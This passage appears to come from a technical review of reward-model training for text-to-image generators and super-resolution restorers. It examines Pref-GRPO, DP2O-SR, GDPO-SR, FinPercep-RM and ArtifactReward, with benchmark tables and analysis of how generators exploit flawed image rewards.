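The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, generating eight candidates per prompt from the same starting noise, which probably made near-ties more common. The judge was UnifiedReward-Think, a vision-language model that writes out an assessment before choosing. For comparison, they also trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on scores from HPSv2, from HPSv2 and CLIP together, and from UnifiedReward, a related model that scores one image at a time.

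Training on HPSv2 scores produced the over-saturated images described earlier, and adding CLIP reduced the problem without removing it. Under UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark while the reward kept rising. The images degraded sooner under HPSv2, whose scores were also closer together within groups. *Pref-GRPO* presents this as support for its explanation, but with only two reward models, it is just as possible that HPSv2 has a stronger bias. In the sample images, the generator trained on win rates avoided both problems and stayed close to FLUX's original style.

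The main test was UniGenBench, a benchmark the same researchers built. It has 600 prompts, each with one to five specific requirements, such as a facial expression, a hand action or a correctly resolved pronoun. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the image meets each requirement. The results cover 10 broad skills divided into 27 narrower ones. The last three columns of the table are held-out quality metrics.

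| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
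| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO, in the last row, scored 5.84 points higher on UniGenBench than training on UnifiedReward scores. The largest gains were in lettering (34.44 to 47.13) and logical reasoning (32.05 to 44.09). The researchers used the same Gemini-based process to write the training prompts and the benchmark prompts, which probably helped every trained generator on this test. Pref-GRPO's lead over UnifiedReward training was smaller on benchmarks from other teams, at 3.25 points on GenEval and 1.65 on T2I-CompBench.

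Gemini is a reasonable but imperfect judge of these images. On a sample of 400 requirements, it agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time, and 79% on logical reasoning. The three quality metrics are weaker evidence because they also rose in the HPSv2 run, whose images were visibly over-saturated. Their rise under Pref-GRPO therefore does not show that the images look better.

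### Do win rates solve the problem?

*Pref-GRPO* attributes the improvement partly to larger variance, because win rates spread across the range from 0 to 1 while scores bunch together. Under the paper's own formula, the larger variance cannot help, because normalisation removes the difference in spread. If a judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.373, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as the scores 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 gave.

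With raw scores, batch-wide division gives a group of near-copies less weight than a group with large differences in quality. Win rates would remove this safeguard, because every consistently ranked group of the same size has the same spread of win rates and so would get the same weight.

Any benefit of win rates must therefore come from the order of the images, the spacing between them or the treatment of ties.

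Using win rates instead of scores changes the spacing between advantages when one image stands out. For scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.600, the advantages computed from scores are −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73, while those computed from win rates are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Win rates give the outlier less influence, which helps if it scored highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward. In a consistently ranked group of eight, they limit any advantage to 1.53, while scores allow up to 2.65. But they also give the three near-equal images very different advantages. Training now reinforces the third image instead of pushing it down, even though it scored only 0.001 higher than the second.

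If the judge can declare ties and finds all the images equally good, every win rate is the same and the group has no effect, as it should. A judge that must always choose a winner can never produce this result in a group of eight, because each image takes part in seven comparisons and can't win exactly half of them. Some images must therefore end up above the average, even if all eight are identical.

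A judge that sees two images side by side may order the candidates more accurately than a model that scores each one alone. An experiment in *Pref-GRPO* helps separate this effect from that of changing the spacing between rewards. The researchers converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates by counting how many of the other candidates each image outscored, which changes the spacing but keeps the order. This raised the UniGenBench score by 0.70 points, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14, about 88% of the total gain.

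The Pref-GRPO paper nevertheless concludes that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor, because win rates computed from UnifiedReward's scores already weakened the dark drift considerably. The smaller influence of outliers may explain this benefit. The choice of judge, though, seems to matter far more than relative comparison for how well images follow prompts. UnifiedReward-Think may do better because it compares images directly or because it reasons about the prompt before answering. Having it score each image separately would help distinguish these explanations.

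Win rates also change what training aims for. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that the win rates in a group always add up to the same total, so training cannot raise the group's average reward. If the judge picks a winner in every comparison, the average is always 0.5. Training still reinforces images that beat others from the same generator, but the reward curve stays flat whether the images are getting better or worse, so developers need held-out metrics to tell which is happening. The reward also sets no limit on how far a trait can be pushed. Even when all the images are highly saturated, the most saturated one can still win.

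### The cost of comparisons and the risk of a biased judge

Comparing every pair in a group of $G$ takes $G(G-1)/2$ judgements, which is 28 for eight candidates, 120 for 16 and 276 for 24. *Pref-GRPO* measured the time on four processors set aside for the reward model. With eight candidates per group, pairwise comparisons took 7 seconds per training step and individual scores took 3. With 16, they took 22 and 5 seconds. *IRPM* (2026) describes schemes from language-model training that need fewer comparisons. A knockout tournament needs roughly $G \log G$, and comparing every candidate with one sampled reference needs a number proportional to $G$.

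Vision-language judges can also favour an image because of where it appears in the request. *Maestro* (2025), a system that improves images by rewriting prompts, reduces this bias by showing each pair equally often in both orders. The request counts in *Pref-GRPO* imply one judgement per pair, so using both orders would double the number of requests. However, position bias is unlikely to make the style drift as long as an image's position is unrelated to its content.

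To test how the judge's mistakes affect training, the researchers reversed a random 10% of its decisions. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the 63.62 obtained with UnifiedReward scores. Random reversals pull each image's expected win rate towards one half but don't change the expected order of the images, so their effects largely average out over many groups.

A consistent bias does not average out. If a judge always picks the darker of two otherwise equal images, the darkest image in a group of eight wins all seven of its comparisons and gets the maximum advantage of 1.53, however small the difference in brightness. Win rates don't prevent this because they record only which image won, not by how much.

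The way developers train a reward model can introduce such a bias. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares two reward models with the same architecture, one trained on human choices between pairs of images and the other on ratings of single images. Both gave each image its own score in training. The generator trained with the ratings-based model produced better-looking images with fewer artifacts. This may be because people choose mainly by texture and aesthetic appeal when both images in a pair show the prompt correctly, as good generators' images usually do.

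Several of the Pref-GRPO researchers later criticised the judge they had used. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) write that judges such as UnifiedReward-Think apply a fixed checklist to every image, which can misguide training. Their replacement chooses criteria to suit the prompt and the images, and using it in Pref-GRPO improved FLUX. The reward model in *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also writes criteria for each case, but it scores each image separately instead of comparing pairs, so a group of eight needs eight judgements rather than 28.

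## Many plausible restorations of one photograph: super-resolution

Super-resolution turns a small or blurry photograph into a larger, sharper one. Because restoration has a correct answer, developers can reward a candidate for matching the original as well as for looking good. These two aims conflict, so reward training for super-resolution mostly involves balancing them.

### Why one input has many sharp versions

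Enlarging a photograph four times in each direction produces 16 pixels for every input pixel. If each input pixel is the average of the 16 it represents, the input determines only that average. A mid-grey pixel could come from plain concrete, from black and white stripes, or from the same stripes with the colours swapped. *Explorable Super Resolution* (2019) shows images with completely different content that are all consistent with the same low-resolution photograph. Noise, blur and JPEG compression destroy further information.

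As *PULSE* (2020) explains, the best answer for a restorer trained to minimise squared error is a weighted average of all the sharp images that shrink to the input. Suppose the original has stripes of black (0) and white (1), and the two arrangements are equally likely. A restorer that picks one at random is either exactly right or wrong by 1 at every pixel, so its average squared error is 0.5. Plain grey is wrong by 0.5 at every pixel, so its squared error is only 0.25, even though the original certainly wasn't grey.

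### Fidelity against a natural look

Other measures of fidelity don't remove the problem. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) count restored images as more natural the closer their distribution is to that of real photographs. If the two distributions are identical, nobody can tell restored images from real ones better than by guessing. They proved that, for any measure of distortion, there is a limit at which a restorer can improve its fidelity only by making its images look less natural, and vice versa.

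For squared error, *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the exact limit:

$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\big)^2$$

Here $P$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the restorations and real photographs. It measures how far pixel values must move to turn one collection of images into the other. $D(P)$ is the lowest squared error possible at that distance, and $D^*$ and $P^*$ are the error and distance of the blurry average. In the striped example, $D^*$ is 0.25 and $P^*$ is 0.5, so perfectly natural restorations have an error of at least 0.5.

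In general, a natural look never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. One way to turn the first collection into the second is to move each blurry average to its own original. The average squared distance of this move is $D^*$, so $(P^*)^2$ cannot be larger than $D^*$. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by 3 decibels (dB). Going only halfway from the blurry average to a perfectly natural look adds a quarter of the extra error.

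Most restorers probably don't reach this limit, so training can still improve both qualities at once. But a natural look alone is not enough, because an unrelated real photograph would look natural and still be useless as a restoration.

### DP2O-SR: several pairs from one group

In *DP2O-SR*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two restorers built on text-to-image generators. C-SD2 uses Stable Diffusion 2 and has 0.8 billion weights, while C-FLUX uses FLUX and has 12 billion. Both receive the low-resolution photograph through an added network branch and start from random noise, so each seed gives a different restoration. Wu and colleagues degraded 30,000 high-quality images and generated 64 candidates for each. On eight processors, this took 168 hours for C-SD2 and 432 for C-FLUX.

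The reward combines three full-reference metrics (LPIPS, TOPIQ-FR and AFINE-FR) with six no-reference metrics, including MANIQA, MUSIQ and Q-Align. LPIPS, for example, compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images instead of comparing their pixels. For each metric, the program rescales the scores $s$ so that the worst candidate for a photograph gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then gives each kind of metric half the weight:

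$$R_m = \frac{0.5}{3}\sum_{\text{full-ref.}} \bar s_m + \frac{0.5}{6}\sum_{\text{no-ref.}} \bar s_m, \qquad \bar s_m = \frac{s_m - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

In Wu and colleagues' sample images, training on only the full-reference half gave overly smooth pictures, while training on only the no-reference half gave invented details. A drawback of the rescaling is that a metric on which the candidates barely differ counts as much as one on which they differ widely. This is the near-tie problem from Pref-GRPO, but here it occurs within the reward itself.

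Wu and colleagues train with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse images. An earlier version for diffusion models, Diffusion-DPO, used a single best and worst image for each input. DP2O-SR pairs each of the $N$ highest-scoring candidates with each of the $N$ lowest-scoring ones, so $N = 8$ gives 64 pairs.

To train on a pair, the program blends noise $\varepsilon$ into each image and checks whether the restorer now predicts that noise better than the reference model does:

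$$\Delta(x) = \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2 - \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\|^2$$

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta(x_w) - \Delta(x_l)]\big)$$

For C-FLUX, velocity replaces noise. A negative $\Delta$ means that the restorer has become better than the reference model at denoising that image, and so more likely to produce it. The loss falls when this improvement is larger for the better image $x_w$ than for the worse image $x_l$. Because DPO needs neither the probabilities of sampling steps nor new samples, Wu and colleagues could generate all the candidates before training. The candidates therefore don't reflect what the restorer learns during training, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation of the method.

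They also give more weight to pairs with a large reward gap and to groups with a wide spread of rewards $\sigma_g$:

$$w = \big(|R_w - R_l| + 1 - \mu_{\text{gap}}\big)\,\big(\sigma_g + 1 - \mu_\sigma\big)$$

where $\mu_{\text{gap}}$ is the average gap in the group and $\mu_\sigma$ is the average spread across groups. If the average gap is 0.4, a pair with a gap of 0.6 gets a weight of 1.2 from the first factor. The second factor is meant to favour photographs whose restorations differ most in quality. But since every metric runs from 0 to 1 in every group, a wide spread mainly shows that the metrics agree on the ranking. In any case, the weighting had little effect. It raised the final reward from 0.645 to 0.651, whereas the first 500 training steps took C-FLUX from about 0.51 to 0.65.

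### Group size, pair selection and model scale

Larger groups made training more stable and raised the final reward, though the gains shrank as the group approached 64 candidates. C-SD2 did best when keeping the top and bottom quarters of the group to form pairs. Smaller shares often made its reward collapse, while larger ones slowed its learning. C-FLUX did best with the top and bottom sixteenths and worse with the top and bottom halves. Wu and colleagues settled on eight from each end of 32 candidates for C-SD2 and four from each end of 64 for C-FLUX.

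Using a smaller share gives more contrast but fewer examples. If rewards follow a bell curve, the better and worse images in a pair differ on average by about 2.5 standard deviations when they come from the top and bottom quarters, and by 3.9 when they come from the top and bottom sixteenths. Wu and colleagues suggest that a large model can learn from a few strong contrasts, while a small one overfits to them and needs more varied pairs. This is plausible, but C-SD2 and C-FLUX also differ in architecture and in how they generate images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

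### What improved under DP2O-SR

The table shows some of the results on RealSR, a benchmark of real photographs taken at different focal lengths. The first five metrics were part of the reward.

| Metric | C-SD2 before | C-SD2 after | C-FLUX before | C-FLUX after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.415 | 0.405 | 0.400 | 0.402 |
| TOPIQ-FR | 0.476 | 0.466 | 0.482 | 0.487 |
| AFINE-FR (lower is better) | −0.658 | −0.333 | −0.592 | −0.610 |
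| MUSIQ | 70.44 | 73.16 | 69.60 | 72.77 |
| Q-Align | 3.65 | 4.02 | 3.65 | 4.15 |
| VQ-R1 (no-reference, held out) | 4.08 | 4.21 | 4.02 | 4.32 |
| NIMA (no-reference, held out) | 4.99 | 5.23 | 4.98 | 5.07 |
| PSNR (full-reference, held out) | 23.61 | 22.49 | 23.58 | 23.49 |

Across both restorers, the no-reference metrics in the reward improved in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the full-reference metrics improved in only three of six. Equal weights do not give the two halves of the reward equal influence. If the six no-reference metrics usually give high scores to the same candidates and the three full-reference metrics do not, the no-reference average varies more within a group and largely determines the ranking. C-SD2 also lost 1.12 dB of PSNR, which corresponds to about 29% more squared error, while C-FLUX lost almost none.

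High no-reference scores are weak evidence that a diffusion-based restorer produces good images. Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (*DISRQAD*, 2026) collected human ratings of 14,000 restored images and found that the rank correlation between Q-Align's scores and these ratings was 0.81 for older restorers but 0.42 for diffusion-based ones. For MUSIQ, it fell from 0.61 to 0.27. The drop may be partly because diffusion-based restorations vary less in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

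Ten participants per restorer compared the trained and untrained versions on 20 scenes and preferred the trained one 67.5% of the time for C-SD2 and 69.5% for C-FLUX. They saw the low-resolution photograph but not the original, so they could judge whether a restoration was plausible but not whether its details were correct. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the untrained C-FLUX put nine dots on dice that showed six, and the trained version restored the six. Without the original, a participant could have recognized this error only by knowing that a die face has at most six dots.

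Training also made the restorations more alike in quality. Across ten restorations of each photograph, the standard deviation of MUSIQ scores fell from 2.15 to 0.93 for C-FLUX, and the worst candidates improved the most. This suits photo restoration, where a person usually wants one dependable result, though in text-to-image generation developers might worry that such a change meant a loss of variety.

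### GDPO-SR: adding noise to a one-step restorer

C-FLUX takes 25 steps to restore a photograph and C-SD2 takes 50. One-step restorers instead pass the low-resolution photograph through the network once. In tests reported in *GDPO-SR* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026), this took about 0.11 seconds, compared with 2.7 to 10 seconds for multi-step methods. But most one-step restorers use no random noise, so all the candidates in a group would be identical and every advantage would be zero.

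Yi and colleagues' restorer adds noise to the compressed photograph, $z_{\text{LR}}$, before the single pass. It uses one setting for how much noise to add and another for how much to remove:

$$\tilde z = \sqrt{\alpha_{\text{add}}}\, z_{\text{LR}} + \sqrt{\beta_{\text{add}}}\,\varepsilon, \qquad z_{\text{SR}} = \frac{\tilde z - \sqrt{\beta_{\text{diff}}}\;\varepsilon_\theta(\tilde z)}{\sqrt{\alpha_{\text{diff}}}}$$

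In each setting, $\alpha + \beta = 1$, and a larger $\beta$ means more noise. If the network predicted the added noise exactly, the result would be

$$z_{\text{SR}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_{\text{add}}}}{\sqrt{\alpha_{\text{diff}}}}\, z_{\text{LR}} + \frac{\sqrt{\beta_{\text{add}}} - \sqrt{\beta_{\text{diff}}}}{\sqrt{\alpha_{\text{diff}}}}\,\varepsilon$$

Yi and colleagues print $\sqrt{\beta_{\text{diff}}}$ in the second denominator, but substituting the first equation into the second gives this version. They add noise at level 250 on a scale of 1,000 and remove it at level 100. With Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the result is about $0.87\,z_{\text{LR}} + 0.26\,\varepsilon$, so some of the noise always reaches the output and makes each candidate different.

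The approximation explains only part of what happens. A network that predicted the noise exactly would return the low-resolution photograph with leftover noise instead of restoring it. In Yi and colleagues' tests, restorations also varied when the two settings were equal, contrary to the formula, and they varied more at higher noise levels, so much of the variety must come from how the network responds to the noise. Raising both settings together produced richer detail but lower fidelity. Adding noise at 250 and removing it at 100 was a compromise.

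How the candidates are made to differ affects what the model can learn from them. Yi and colleagues also tried varying the amount of added noise, or the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the text prompt steers the result. Both methods improved MUSIQ scores but made LPIPS scores worse than the untrained restorer's. When these settings vary, candidates that look more natural tend to be less faithful, and vice versa. Drawing different random noise at a fixed setting occasionally produces a candidate that is both more natural and more faithful, which training can reinforce.

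In *IRPO*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a deterministic restorer random in another way, by adding small output heads that draw four control values at random. These values set how the network separates coarse from fine detail and how it mixes the results. Each group has four candidates, which differ in how the network processes the photograph rather than in noise that it turns into detail. This suits IRPO's main aim, fidelity. After training, the restorer uses the average control values, so it is deterministic again.

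### A reward that depends on texture

GDPO-SR's reward uses PSNR for fidelity and the average of MANIQA and MUSIQ for appearance. The balance depends on the photograph. The program divides it into small patches and measures how complex the edges in each patch are. The smooth share of the image, $\rho_s$, becomes the weight of PSNR, and the detailed share, $\rho_d$, becomes the weight of the no-reference metrics:

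$$R_i = \rho_s\, \bar s_i^{\,\text{PSNR}} + \rho_d\, \frac{\bar s_i^{\,\text{MANIQA}} + \bar s_i^{\,\text{MUSIQ}}}{2}$$

Suppose candidate A has a rescaled PSNR of 1.0 and an appearance score of 0.2, while candidate B has 0.3 and 0.9. In a photograph that is 70% smooth, such as a boat under a clear sky, A scores higher, 0.76 to 0.48. In a photograph of foliage that is 20% smooth, B scores higher, 0.78 to 0.36. Favoring appearance makes sense for leaves, because few people care exactly where each one is. But lettering and brickwork also have complex edges, and a wrong detail there is an error. Yi and colleagues themselves give buildings as an example of scenes where fidelity matters more.

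Compared with fixed weights of one half, the changing weights raised MUSIQ from 68.42 to 69.42 but made LPIPS slightly worse (0.2675 against 0.2660), although the paper reports that they did better on every metric. If most of the training photographs are more than half detailed, the changing weights favour appearance more on average than the fixed weights do. A comparison with fixed weights set to the same average would show whether adapting the weights to each photograph helps.

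GDPO-SR generates six new candidates per photograph during training, computes their group-relative advantages $A_i$, and uses them in a loss like DPO's:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\omega \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \Delta(x_i)\Big)$$

With two candidates, the advantages are 1 and −1, and the formula becomes the DPO loss for one pair. On RealSR, this method gave a PSNR of 25.48, compared with 25.41 for Diffusion-DPO and 25.10 for DanceGRPO, which had the highest MUSIQ of the three. Yi and colleagues argue that GRPO loses fidelity because it calculates the probability of the whole image and misses local detail. This explanation is doubtful because the log-probability of a Gaussian step is also a sum of squared errors over the whole image, much like $\Delta$, and both methods give the image a single advantage.

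### Results inside and outside the reward

The table compares the restorer before and after GDPO-SR training. The RealSR figures are averages over 50 runs on 100 photographs, with different noise in each run, and the DIV2K figures cover 3,000 artificially degraded images.

| Metric | RealSR before | RealSR after | DIV2K before | DIV2K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In the reward* | | | | |
| PSNR | 25.27 | 25.49 | 23.83 | 23.92 |
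| MANIQA | 0.646 | 0.661 | 0.630 | 0.642 |
| MUSIQ | 68.85 | 69.21 | 68.20 | 68.80 |
| *Held out, full-reference* | | | | |
| SSIM | 0.735 | 0.734 | 0.613 | 0.612 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.269 | 0.267 | 0.285 | 0.290 |
| DISTS (lower is better) | 0.200 | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.197 |
| *Held out, no-reference* | | | | |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.662 | 0.677 | 0.676 | 0.693 |
| AFINE (lower is better) | 19.28 | 18.19 | 41.76 | 41.56 |

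Every metric in the reward improved on both benchmarks, as did the held-out no-reference metrics. The held-out full-reference metrics changed little on RealSR, and all three got slightly worse on DIV2K. PSNR rose on DIV2K, so the restored images were closer to the originals in pixel values but further from them in structure and texture. The changes are small, and Yi and colleagues report no human comparisons that could show whether they matter.

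Larger groups improved appearance more than fidelity. Increasing the group size from four candidates to six raised MANIQA from 0.649 to 0.662 and left PSNR almost unchanged. With eight, MANIQA barely changed and PSNR fell by 0.14 dB.

Users can also adjust the balance between PSNR and MUSIQ after training by changing the level of added noise. On RealSR, lowering it from 250 to 150 raises PSNR from 25.48 to 25.85 and lowers MUSIQ from 69.42 to 68.09. Raising it to 350 lowers PSNR to 24.84 and raises MUSIQ to 70.14.

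In Yi and colleagues' comparison, DP2O-SR favors appearance over fidelity much more than GDPO-SR does, with a PSNR of 22.39 dB and a MUSIQ of 73.24. Its PSNR is 3.1 dB lower than GDPO-SR's, which means about twice the squared error. Reward training didn't cause the whole gap, because the two methods' starting restorers already differed by about 1.6 dB.

### FinPercep-RM: a reward with a map of defects

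Full-reference metrics can't score restorations of low-resolution photographs that have no originals to compare against. *OARS* (2026) adds a second stage of training on such photographs, where the reward comes entirely from a learned model, so any flaw that the model misses can become more common in the restorations.

No-reference metrics are especially likely to miss local flaws because they reduce the whole picture to one number. A row of garbled windows might cover 2% of a photograph and hardly affect its score, while extra sharpness everywhere raises the score noticeably. A restorer that sharpens the picture but garbles the windows therefore gets a higher reward. *FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in three restorers trained on the metric CLIP-IQA. Their pictures developed local artifacts and a painted look, and the other metrics fell while CLIP-IQA rose.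 The table shows the results for one restorer, DiT4SR, on RealSR.

| Training reward | CLIP-IQA | MUSIQ | MANIQA | LIQE | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 68.07 | 0.661 | 3.98 | 0.319 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.596 | 66.79 | 0.642 | 3.86 | 0.332 |
| FinPercep-RM | 0.598 | 70.89 | 0.678 | 4.29 | 0.302 |

These runs used ReFL, which follows the reward's gradient. On another benchmark, training on CLIP-IQA with DPO or GRPO also lowered MANIQA and LIQE, so the problem came mainly from the reward. However, *Enhancing Diffusion-based Restoration Models via Difficulty-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with IQA Reward* (2025) reports that quality metrics work well as rewards. DP2O-SR averages nine metrics, which leaves less to gain from exploiting any one of them.

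FinPercep-RM keeps CLIP-IQA's image encoder and adds a decoder that draws a map of defects, with a value between 0 and 1 at each point. It then multiplies the encoder's features $f$ by this map $M$ before a small network calculates the score:

$$S = \text{MLP}\big(f \odot M\big)$$

Where the map is close to zero, the features nearly vanish, so the score depends mostly on the regions the map marks as defective. When Liu, Fan and colleagues instead calculated the score and the map separately and added them, MUSIQ on the RealLQ250 benchmark fell from 73.46 to 72.33.

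To get pictures with defects in known places for training the map, they degraded clean photographs, restored them with several diffusion models, and pasted parts of the restorations into the originals. Some pasted regions had random shapes and others followed the outlines of objects. The correct map for each of the 30,000 pictures combines the difference in pixel values with the difference in features from DINOv3, a vision model. The reward model also learns to score the original above the mixed picture, and the mixed picture above the full restoration.

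This treats every departure from the original as a defect, even a leaf in a different place. In use, the reward model receives only the restoration, so it can learn what typical restoration errors look like but not which plausible details are false. The fixed ranking is also sometimes wrong. In one of Kukuzei and colleagues' examples, people rated a diffusion-based restoration above the original photograph.

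Training on the full reward model from the start was unstable, because small local changes could alter the reward sharply before the restorer had learned the basics. Liu, Fan and colleagues therefore train the two models together, from easy to hard. The restorer begins with plain CLIP-IQA as its reward. They then add a small decoder to the reward model and enlarge it in stages, training the restorer on each new version. Without this schedule, reward training raised DiT4SR's MUSIQ score on RealLQ250 only from 71.83 to 71.98. The changing reward may also help by giving the restorer less time to exploit the weaknesses of any one version.

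MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE also give each picture a single score, so better scores can't show that local defects are gone. The user study is more direct evidence. Participants preferred the trained DiT4SR to the original version 78.9% of the time for realism and 76.8% for fidelity.

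## How image rewards are exploited: ArtifactReward and Adv-GRPO

FinPercep-RM uses a map of local defects because image-restoration models had learned to score well with garbled details. Text-to-image generators have the same problem. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, trained a generator on four rewards, and it produced malformed objects with each one. To counter this, they added another reward, ArtifactReward, for images without such flaws. Adv-GRPO instead retrains the reward model along with the generator, so that an exploit stops raising the reward.

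### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues used Janus-Pro-1B, which generates a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates text. They trained it separately with four rewards: the preference model HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, HPS and the detector together, and ORM, a vision-language model that checks whether a picture matches its prompt. They planned about 3,000 steps for each run.

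Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores, but the detector and ORM scores clearly fell. The pictures had rich backgrounds and vivid, often over-saturated colours, and their objects were less accurate. The run's metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

In the detector and ORM runs, by contrast, the score used as the reward rose while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. The images became simple scenes with the main objects in the centre and little behind them. A detector does not score the background, and ORM was trained on prompts that were mostly about objects, so neither reward encouraged the generator to keep a background.

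The combined reward gave steadier but smaller gains. Models trained on it still produced over-saturated images, which Hong and colleagues attributed to HPS dominating the training. PickScore did not rise consistently in any of the runs, even though it is a preference model like HPS, so much of the gain on HPS was probably specific to HPS.

All four runs produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head, which Hong and colleagues describe as a form of reward hacking. But the untrained generator probably made many of the same mistakes. It scored 0.764 on EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a vision-language model judges how faithful pictures are to reality, and the four trained versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784. On another benchmark, WISE, GPT-4o rated all four as more realistic than the original. So for the small generator,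 the rewards mostly failed to remove existing flaws.

The evidence of harm is stronger for the larger Janus-Pro-7B. Hong and colleagues found that its WISE realism score fell from 0.547 to 0.475 after HPS training and to 0.517 after detector training.

Other work points to similar problems. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained on HPSv3 made attractive, people-centred pictures that missed details of the prompt. In *AdvDMD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-step generator on HPS. Compared with the original generator running 40 steps, it had a higher HPS score (0.324 versus 0.282) but a lower DeQA score (3.91 versus 4.14), and parts of its pictures were blurred. Some of the blur may come from using fewer steps.

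### Can reward models detect malformed objects?

To test this directly, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of generated images. Each pair shared a prompt, but people had judged one image clean and the other to contain artifacts. A reward model received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
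|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57. HPS and DeQA are within that range. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA are below it, so they gave the flawed images higher scores more often than not, and training on them could make artifacts more common. Several studies use DeQA as a held-out metric for image quality, but judging by this test, a steady DeQA score is weak evidence that hands and rackets have the right shape.

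The detector, ORM and UnifiedReward failed differently, by giving both images in many pairs the same score. Training can't favour the clean image in those pairs. When the scores differed, the three models favoured the clean image 74% to 78% of the time, close to ArtifactReward's 80%, although these pairs may have been the easier ones.

One pair of images shows both failures. For the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", HPS gave the flawed image 0.336 and the clean one 0.329. The detector gave both 0.4, and ORM gave both 1.0. The sum of the three rewards would still be higher for the flawed image. Combining rewards therefore helps only in part. It can balance biases that point in different directions, such as those towards vivid colour and plain backgrounds, but it can't correct a flaw that none of the rewards measures.

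### Building ArtifactReward from a better question

ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains artifacts. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

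Hong and colleagues left the model's weights alone and improved the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images. They began with a single short question about unrealistic artifacts. In each round, the program tries the current instructions on the labelled images and collects the mistakes. A language model then reviews a sample of these mistakes and rewrites the instruction to avoid them. The program scores every old and new version by the log-likelihood of the correct labels,

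$$y\log p_{\text{yes}} + (1-y)\log(1-p_{\text{yes}})$$

where $y$ is 1 for a flawed image and 0 for a clean one, and keeps the best few for the next round. One resulting instruction lists things to look for, including irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors. It also tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements, which should reduce the penalty for a picture that is meant to look strange.

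Hong and colleagues don't say whether these 200 or so images are separate from the 202 test pairs, so the accuracy of 0.80 may partly come from testing the instruction on examples used to develop it. The other reward models had no such advantage. The problem is limited because a short instruction can't encode hundreds of images, but choosing the best of many versions still favours those that did well on these examples by chance. With 200 examples, an accuracy near 0.80 has a standard error of about three percentage points, so this selection could add a few points to the result.

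### What ArtifactReward adds and costs

A better test is whether adding ArtifactReward improves generators on other benchmarks. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings on WISE for Janus-Pro-1B, trained with and without ArtifactReward. T2I-R1 is an existing method that combines four rewards, including HPS, the detector and ORM.

| Main reward | Realism without | Realism with | Aesthetics without | Aesthetics with |
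|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

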